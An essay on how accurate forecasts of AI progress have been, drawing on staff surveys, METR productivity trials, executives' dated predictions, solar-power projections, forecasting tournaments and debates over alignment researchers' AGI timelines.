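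The survey question covered discoveries at the level of a Nobel Prize, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Someone who had physics or medicine in mind could reasonably expect a longer wait, because discoveries there usually need experiments, whereas a computer can check many proofs. The 2024 chemistry prize shows how vague the question is. Half of it went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, yet most people would credit that discovery to the humans who built the system.

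On the natural reading, the 91% were right with years to spare, whereas wishful thinking or selection would have made their forecasts too early. This doesn't show that their other answers are equally good. The mathematical results came in a single wave, so an optimist who forecast several of them correctly was right about one underlying trend and deserves less credit than they would for several independent successes.

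The polling company asked another 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, before OpenAI posted its manuscripts. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, according to the Korean summary. That was the largest change in the survey.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

The forecast that AI will do most of the staff's own work by 2030 hasn't been resolved yet, and it depends more on personal experience. The gap in implied growth also depends more on personal experience, and the answers about time savings contributed most to it. If people can't tell how much time AI saves them, these answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

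METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large, established software projects.

1. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
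2. The researchers decided at random, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. There were 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average.
3. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time. They recorded their screens and reported how long they took.
4. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

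The researchers also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

AI slowed the programmers down, but they finished the trial believing it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup they believed they had. They may have misjudged it because typing less feels like saving time, while the time spent waiting for the AI, reading its code and correcting it is easy to forget.

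These programmers did not work for AI companies, so owning shares in one can't explain their mistake. Being an outsider did not prevent the error either, since the outside experts' estimates were less accurate than the programmers'. The programmers had learned something from experience before the trial began, but several more weeks of it changed their average estimate by only four percentage points.

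METR no longer found a slowdown in its second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Returning programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

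METR thought both figures were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and AI presumably helped most with those tasks. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on any one task. The tools were much stronger again by the end of 2026, so neither experiment measures how much they help now.

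Programmers may have kept overestimating how much time AI tools saved them even after the tools stopped slowing them down. In the first trial, they thought their tasks had taken 80% of the usual time, but the tasks had really taken 119%, about one and a half times as long as they believed. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, a task they thought took a quarter of the usual time would really take about 37% of it. That would still be a very large saving, though smaller than the staff claimed. The factor may be different for other programmers and other generations of tools.

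Company records are a better guide than impressions. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so an employee may have adopted one just when a suitable project came along. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code now takes less effort to produce, so its value has probably risen less than its volume. Wilmers and colleagues also found that employees were closing more sales and processing more contracts, which are harder to inflate than code volume.

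### Ninety per cent of code in six months

Company leaders make their forecasts in public, where investors, customers and possible recruits are listening, so they have a stronger reporting incentive than staff who answer an internal poll. Leaders also sometimes give a date, which lets other people score their forecasts.

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, so he was not forecasting that they would lose their jobs.

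The six months ran out in September 2025, and the forecast had failed for software in general. Google had put AI's share of its new code at over 30% that spring, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had put it at 20% to 30% for some of his company's projects. Those shares were growing quickly, but nothing suggested that the whole industry had reached 90%.

Amodei said in October that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought this was probably true only if read generously, for example if it applied to particular teams or included throwaway scripts. His doubts look reasonable in hindsight. More than a year later, Zhou puts Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase at "over 80%". This could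 still mean 90%, but a company that had passed 90% of merged code in 2025 would be unlikely to use the lower figure in 2026.

Amodei was right about the direction of change. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and a sceptic who thought in March 2025 that this would take ten years made a far larger error than he did. But his own error was large relative to the time he allowed. He expected this within six months, but it took at least twice as long even at his own company, and longer elsewhere. A software firm that had stopped hiring programmers in 2025 because of his forecast would have regretted it.

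### Other dated claims

Amodei's forecast became famous partly because it was easy to check. The claims below are also among the better known, and journalists repeat bold claims more often than cautious ones, so the share that came true is weak evidence about leaders in general.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Missed |
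| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Agents arrived, but most companies' output did not visibly change that year |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | Missed in general, disputed at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Reached in mathematics, not yet shown in most disciplines |
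| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights, probably in 2026 | Right |

Musk spoke in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Altman's two claims come from the essays *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*, and Anthropic's from its advice to the White House on AI policy.

The leaders forecast what AI would be able to do more accurately than how widely people would use it. OpenAI's mathematical results were enough to fulfill Altman's forecast about new insights, and one laboratory could produce them. But for AI to write 90% of all code, millions of programmers and their employers had to change how they worked. The technology executives who in 2015 expected driverless cars and implanted phones by 2025 made a similar mistake. People inside a company can see its next model, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly a bank or a hospital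 will adopt it. The survey's main questions were only about ability, which may have helped Anthropic's staff.

Altman's wording also protected him, because a forecast that agents "may" join the workforce is not wrong if they fail to do so. Amodei used "may" for his twelve-month forecast but not for his six-month one, which is the one people remember. Leaders who learn from this will give fewer checkable dates, which would make their record look better without making their forecasts more accurate.

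Reporting incentives may explain some of the differences between leaders' forecasts. In March 2025, the month of Amodei's forecast, Hassabis said that human-level AI was five to ten years away. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which belongs to a very profitable company, whereas Anthropic was raising billions of dollars from outside investors. But the two men may also have sincerely disagreed, and Hassabis was using a demanding definition of human-level AI.

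### Hassabis and Legg on AGI

Hassabis has since brought his forecast forward. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. An AI that could do almost any office job could still fail one test he has proposed, which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

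Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, uses a lower bar that he calls "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

Hassabis predicts late 2028 or 2029 and Legg says probably before 2028, but their dates may differ only because their definitions do. Both dates are much earlier than the independent experts' median of 2050, though those experts were asked about a milestone different from either man's.

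Legg's forecast is unusually old. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He had helped found DeepMind the year before, so he already had a career and a company at stake. His 50% date was then seventeen years away, close to the usual twenty, but he has kept that date as it approached instead of pushing it back. It could still be wrong, and a forecast of 65% allows for that. Anyone scoring it must first agree with him on which cognitive tasks people can typically do.

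## Detached forecasters who were too pessimistic

Shane Legg has a large stake in AI, yet the date he gave in 2011 for human-level AI still looks reasonable. Many people distrust forecasts from someone in his position and prefer those of official agencies or superforecasters, who have less to gain. That preference makes sense only if people with less at stake forecast better. Solar power is a good test of this, because an official agency and two groups of advocates published projections for many of the same years.

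### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments on energy and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The advocates were Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, and the European Photovoltaic Industry Association (EPIA), whose members sold solar equipment. The table compares a projection from their *Solar Generation* (2001) with several from the IEA. The IEA's 2010 figures come from *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), an article by the German broadcaster DW, and its 2012 figures come from *World Energy Outlook 2012*. Gigawatts (GW) measure the most power the equipment can deliver, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the electricity it produces.

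| Projection | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace and EPIA, 2001: solar capacity in 2020 | 207 GW | Already 402 GW in 2017 |
| IEA, 2010: solar capacity in 2017 | about 85 GW | 402 GW |
| IEA, 2010: nuclear capacity in 2017 | 470 GW | 353 GW |
| IEA, 2012, main scenario: solar electricity in 2035 | 846 TWh | Already 2,778 TWh in 2025 |
| IEA, 2012, strongest climate policies: solar electricity in 2035 | 1,371 TWh | Already 2,778 TWh in 2025 |

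The 2025 figure comes from PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* (2026).

Advocates forecast the growth of solar power more accurately than the IEA did. The IEA's 2010 scenario had the world adding less than 10 GW of solar a year, which would have brought the total to no more than about 115 GW in 2020. In 2001, Greenpeace and EPIA had forecast 207 GW for 2020. According to Motherboard's *Guess who accurately predicted the explosion of the clean energy market*, the consulting firm Meister reviewed fifteen years of wind and solar projections and found that nearly all were too low and only the boldest, such as Greenpeace's, came close.

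But the advocates' forecasts were also too low. A later report in their series, *Solar Generation 6*, lists five earlier projections of how much solar the world would install in 2009. They range from 2.2 to 5.2 GW, and the actual figure was 7.2 GW.

Most of these errors came from modestly underestimating growth rates. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) found that the IEA assumed growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while solar capacity grew by an average of 38%. Over ten years, capacity grows nearly sixfold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. Greenpeace's boldest scenarios from 2007 to 2010 began with fast growth but assumed it would slow to between 24% and 32% a year, and solar kept growing faster than that.

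Greenpeace's record is less impressive than it can seem, because we remember it only because solar succeeded. In the same way, we remember Bitcoin's early buyers and forget people who were equally sure of other currencies. Anyone who had trusted nuclear power's enthusiasts as much would have shared the IEA's mistake of expecting far more nuclear capacity than the world built.

### What the agency's scenarios were for

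The IEA told DW that its *Outlook* contains scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario works out what would follow from certain assumptions without claiming that they will come true. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains the three scenarios the agency used in 2018. In the Current Policies Scenario, governments let policies lapse when they expire. In the New Policies Scenario, they renew them, and in the Sustainable Development Scenario, they adopt stronger ones.

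The distinction between a scenario and a forecast matters a great deal for scoring. The IEA's 2019 article *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* reports that China set a target in 2008 of 1.8 GW of solar by 2020, and had raised it to 105 GW by the end of 2016. It adds that China accounted for three quarters of the world's growth in solar over the five years to 2017. A scenario written in 2010 that held policy steady was bound to miss this, and its modellers could fairly say that they had never predicted what the Chinese government would do.

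Unexpected policies explain only part of the error, however, because even the scenarios that assumed strong climate policies were too low. In 2025 the world produced twice as much solar electricity as the most ambitious 2012 scenario had projected for 2035. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland write in pv magazine that the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 has solar installations peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world installed about that much in 2025.

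Koomey also found the scenarios internally inconsistent. The New Policies Scenario projected that the world would install the same amount of solar every year for two decades. The cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20% to 25% each time the total number produced doubles, so two decades of steady installation would make them much cheaper, and annual installations should then rise even if no government changes its policy.

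The agency also publishes a five-year outlook for renewable energy, which it does call a forecast. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found that in successive editions the agency had expected growth to level off immediately, although it had increased every year for a decade. In 2016 the agency forecast that the world would add 134 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds in 2017. According to the figures in DW's article, solar and wind alone added about 151 GW that year.

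### Was the agency detached?

Some critics think the IEA had a stake in its forecasts. Hans-Josef Fell of the Energy Watch Group told DW that the agency reflects its overseeing governments' commitment to fossil fuels. Sven Teske, a researcher in Sydney, said people had told him unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". Teske has a stake too, since he co-signed the foreword to Greenpeace and EPIA's 2001 report. If the critics are right, both sides had a stake, and we can learn little about detached forecasters from the solar case.

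Greenpeace also expected too little solar, which a liking for fossil fuels cannot explain. That explanation also fits poorly with the agency's scenarios for meeting climate goals. *Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025) shows that these had too little solar and too much nuclear power. However, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

A simpler explanation is that everyone assumed very fast growth could not last. That assumption is usually sensible, and the agency gave good reasons for it in its 2019 article. Yearly solar installations had grown 27% a year for five years, but growth depended on government support. Each extra panel is also worth less once many others are producing at midday. Onshore wind installations had fallen for two years in a row even though wind power kept getting cheaper.

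Someone who ignored all this and extended the 27% annual trend from the 97 GW of solar installed in 2017 would have predicted 517 GW for 2024 and 656 GW for 2025. Jäger-Waldau (2025), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, puts the 2024 figure at 597 GW. The industry association SolarPower Europe, in *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), gives a 2025 figure within about 1% of the trend. The trend was less accurate for 2018 to 2021, when it would have given about 730 GW in total and the world seems to have added roughly 600 GW.

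The trend may now be ending. SolarPower Europe expects installations to dip in 2026 before growing again in 2027. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expects about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2025 and 2030, close to the current rate. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who argue for a fully renewable energy system, expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW in the following decade. If installations level off, the agency's flat forecast will finally be right and the advocates' will have been too high.

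### The 2022 tournament

The solar case involves one agency and one technology, and it is unclear how detached the agency was. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a cleaner comparison. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts about catastrophic threats to humanity and related developments. The superforecasters had qualified through their accuracy on other questions, so they had less reason to care whether a particular technology did well.

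*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked:

1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They discussed the questions online with others of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions and forecast again.

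The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts for 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share what they knew. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for four questions about AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. These were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached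 gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, and the superforecasters were more surprised on every question. They gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, or odds of about 42 to 1 against, while the experts gave it 8.6%, or roughly 11 to 1. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On this measure the two forecasts are almost equally bad, scoring 0.95 for 2.3% and 0.84 for 8.6%.

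Like the mathematical results of autumn 2026, these four results all depended on a single trend, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. But an earlier experiment found the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. On tests such as MATH, AI experts and superforecasters both expected much less progress than occurred, and the scores fell far out in the optimistic tail of their predictions.

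### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The tournament also had questions about climate technology, where both groups made the opposite mistake. One was about the cost of green hydrogen, which is hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity. Another was about direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
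|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

No fixed correction for expert optimism would have worked for both AI and climate technology. Replacing every expert forecast in 2022 with the superforecasters' one would have reduced the error on hydrogen from $4 a kilogram to $3, and the carbon capture estimate would have been 32 times too high instead of 60. But it would also have lowered the average probability assigned to the AI results from 24.6% to 9.7%. Adjusting every expert forecast towards faster progress, as the history of solar power might suggest, would have improved the AI forecasts but made both climate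 forecasts worse.

Solar power and AI both had long records of steady improvement, which may explain why forecasters underestimated them. Factories mass-produce solar panels, people can install a few on a roof or a million in a desert, and each doubling in production had cut the price. Direct air capture was still tiny, and the experts' median forecast was sixty times the size it actually reached. Another possible explanation is that people overestimate technologies that require large construction projects and underestimate software. That fits the AI company leaders' forecasts, which were more accurate about what AI could do than about how widely people would use it, but it doesn't fit solar power, which also requires a lot of construction. The record of improvement fits the cases here, but some other explanation could easily fit them just as well.

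Desire might also have influenced both groups. Almost everyone would like cheap hydrogen and cleaner air, while participants in a tournament about existential risk had reasons to worry about rapid progress in AI. The errors went in the directions we would see if people expect too much of what they hope for and too little of what they dread. The evidence for this is thin, because there are only six questions and a high score on a reading test is not frightening in itself. The organisers also didn't vary what anyone wanted, whereas Engelmann and colleagues did so by threatening people with electric shocks.

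### Equal accuracy and simple rules

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Subject knowledge and forecasting skill therefore seem to have helped about equally.

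The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This may also explain why superforecasters did badly on AI. Someone who expects most dramatic changes not to happen will do well on most subjects in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and bioweapons, but will do badly when a technology advances suddenly.

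Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. A median can cancel out mistakes in opposite directions, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating AI.

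The Institute had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but the most accurate participants were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than the least accurate. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. One person's verdict is an odd way to settle the question, but 1% looks much too low after the advances of 2026.

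### Forecasts of AI in 2025

The tournament's experts did better on AI than its superforecasters, but still expected too little progress. A group that expected very fast progress might therefore have done better than either. The research group Epoch AI and two other organisations scored predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about what would happen by the end of that year.

Most respondents found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran it. Half expected machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The respondents were not detached, though their stake was more often fear or professional interest than hope.

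| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
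| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The survey took place while models were improving quickly. Some people answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, so the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks in the table.

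Forecasters were too cautious about revenue, which Epoch AI found the most striking result. The three companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that this explains only part of the error. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a rate of about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

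The forecasters predicted three times as much public concern as there was. Some expected worry about jobs and AI safety to surge. Of all the errors in the survey, this looks most like one caused by belonging to a community, because people who spend their days thinking about a danger may overestimate how soon everyone else will. But the answers were round guesses about a very small number, and Epoch AI cautions against reading much into them.

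The survey's respondents shared many of the same interests, but those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for the coming year than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected the machines later did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

One reason may be that people disagree less about how AI will score on benchmarks than about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Both can expect high scores, because Erdil doubts that benchmark scores are much evidence of how close AI is to doing real jobs. A forecaster could therefore predict next year's scores correctly and still be wrong by twenty years about when AGI will arrive.

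These enthusiasts were predicting one year ahead, instead of nearly three like the superforecasters of 2022, and they had already seen two years of rapid progress. The comparison therefore doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

### The expert panel of spring 2026

Superforecasters have also changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters who answer questions regularly. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AI that outperforms very good professionals was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047, so the group that was more cautious in 2022 now expected it slightly sooner. Both groups gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. The question asked when most of the panel would agree that such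 AI exists, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so a person who expects the panel to be slow to agree might give a later date than the one when they think such AI will arrive.

The superforecasters had also changed their views more than experts or the public over the previous nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the panel in 2025 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. One would expect this of superforecasters if they respond well to new evidence, even if they started out too sceptical. Anyone who still adjusts their AI dates to allow for their old pessimism may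 therefore be correcting an error the superforecasters have already fixed.

The panel also forecast a measure that will give an answer much sooner. METR, which ran the experiments on programmers' speed, estimates an AI model's time horizon as follows:

1. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete a range of software tasks.
2. The AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR estimates how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 80%.

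An 80% time horizon of three hours means the model succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a person three hours. The model may finish them much faster.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year that the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year. The figure can't go down, because the forecasts were for the longest horizon that any model had reached. It needed to grow by only another 13% in the remaining seven months to pass the superforecasters' median, and companies have released stronger models since.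 All three groups were therefore almost certainly too low again, even though they were forecasting only eight months ahead.

The panel's forecasts also resemble the IEA's solar projections, in that experts and superforecasters alike seem to have expected a rapid trend to slow down almost as soon as their forecast began. The experts expected the horizon to grow 2.3-fold in the eight months to the end of 2026, and then to take up to four years to grow by about the same factor again. The superforecasters expected the second step to take about two years. There may be good reasons for this pattern, since the medians for the two questions need not describe any one person's view, and some panellists may have thought that METR would run out of tasks long enough to test the best models.

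## The alignment community's own timelines

Alignment researchers try to ensure that very capable AI systems will do what people intend. Many of them think a failure could kill everyone, so they would mostly prefer AGI to arrive late. Yet many expect it long before 2050, the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Ordinary wishful thinking explains this poorly, since few people wish for a catastrophe. But researchers who dread AGI can still benefit from predicting that it will arrive soon.

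### What researchers gain from each date

Money is one motive for early dates, because donors are more likely to fund work on a danger they expect in five years than on one they expect in fifty. Defenders of the field answer that hardly anyone goes into alignment research to get rich, and that most researchers could find well-paid work elsewhere. This is convincing about salaries but less so about organisations, which must keep raising money whatever their staff could earn. Status is another motive, which this answer doesn't address. Someone who has worked on alignment for ten years may have wasted a career if AGI is eighty years away, but if it is close, they have one of the most important jobs in the world and saw the danger before almost everyone else.

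A researcher whose colleagues and friends all expect AGI soon finds it easier to agree with them than to disagree. Some researchers also share the transhumanists' hopes for a longer life, so they can fear AGI and still want it to arrive in their lifetime.

Sensible planning can also distort a researcher's timelines. In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that work on a risk is worth more if the danger comes early, because fewer people will have had time to work on it. A researcher who sees a 20% chance of AGI within five years may therefore be right to spend most of her time preparing for that case. After several years of this, she could easily start to treat it as the most likely case, although the argument for preparing doesn't make it more probable.

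Alignment researchers also have motives to predict late dates. A research project that needs fifteen years is worthless if AGI arrives in three. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 will lose credibility if it doesn't come. Some also believe that explaining why AGI is close would help someone build it, so the people with the earliest dates may be the least willing to defend them in public. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people were worse at recognising a pattern when it meant they might get a shock. If dread of AGI works the same way, alignment researchers' dates are too late.

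Selection can also distort both sides of a comparison between AI experts and superforecasters. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study it, which raises the level of concern among experts. Superforecasters who become very worried may leave general forecasting for AI safety work, which lowers the level of concern among those who remain.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

The best-known accusation of bias came from Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". The essay opens by describing an AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help people build AGI sooner.

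Taylor argued that several pressures made public forecasts too early. The first was money. Henry Markram, for example, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years, and his project later won a very large European grant. The second was secrecy, which prevents outsiders from checking the reasons for a date and makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. The third was the treatment of critics. Taylor looked at how AI researchers on Twitter had answered Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argued that the dominant AI methods could not reason properly, and concluded that the field discouraged public criticism.

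Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex objected to the word "scam" because he thought Taylor was using it for people who honestly reported conclusions they had reached through biased reasoning. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everyone else. Taylor compared the situation to Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme, which worked the same way however much Madoff admitted to himself. She was right that a sincere false forecast can do as much damage as a lie. But the distinction matters to anyone trying to correct the forecast, because a secret ballot would expose a lie but would not correct a sincere mistake.

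Alexander's main objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay to "prove" a bias towards late dates, or towards either American political party. He said Taylor had listed only the pressures towards early dates, without trying to show that they were stronger than the opposing ones. He added that most of the people he knew who forecast early dates worked for nonprofits, so technology companies' incentives did little to explain their forecasts. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have incentives of their own, since a new technology with great risks makes their advice more valuable. Taylor accepted that pressures towards late dates existed, but thought the ones she had described had large effects. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity within ten years.

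Another commenter said that Taylor had misjudged which view was fashionable. Many AI researchers remembered earlier inflated promises that had led to funding cuts, and they associated early dates with hype. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks had all said publicly that AGI was far away. This is a strong objection to the claim that the whole field leaned toward early dates, but it doesn't answer the same claim about the smaller group of people who had chosen to worry about AGI. Hinton and Bengio have since moved to much earlier dates.

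The evidence about critics was also weaker than it looked. One of the researchers Taylor quoted said she had taken his words slightly out of context, and she added a note to the essay. Another commenter thought people were annoyed with Marcus mainly because he seemed to claim credit for ideas they had held for years.

The point about secrecy has held up better. Commenters replied that secrecy can be honest, as it would have been for physicists who thought an atomic bomb was possible. One suggested that forecasters could at least publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they were withholding. Outsiders would still have to take the withheld part on trust. Another commenter recalled that the official case for the American Space Shuttle, that it would save money, made no sense. Soviet planners wrongly assumed that the Americans had a good secret reason, and built a copy.

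Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for early AGI had convinced her. Her account of motives therefore explained a belief she already thought was wrong, and could not show that it was wrong. Her technical judgement now looks poor. A commenter who had worried in 2019 about a coming backlash against AI hype returned to the discussion six years later and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The commenter still thought that AI's boosters had made bad arguments and perhaps should not have called what was coming "AGI", but said that, whatever their incentives, the boosters had been "directionally correct" that most people underrated AI.

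### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Alexander later helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most famous early forecast from this community. It described step by step how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman in 2027. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published it, has since revised the forecast's dates several times and usually explains why.

The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year, the one they thought most likely, and their medians were later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, yet still think it more likely than not that AGI will come after 2028. Several newspapers compared the old modal year with a new median, which exaggerated how much the authors' forecast had changed. The authors had stated their uncertainty, but putting a single year in the title made this mistake easy to make.

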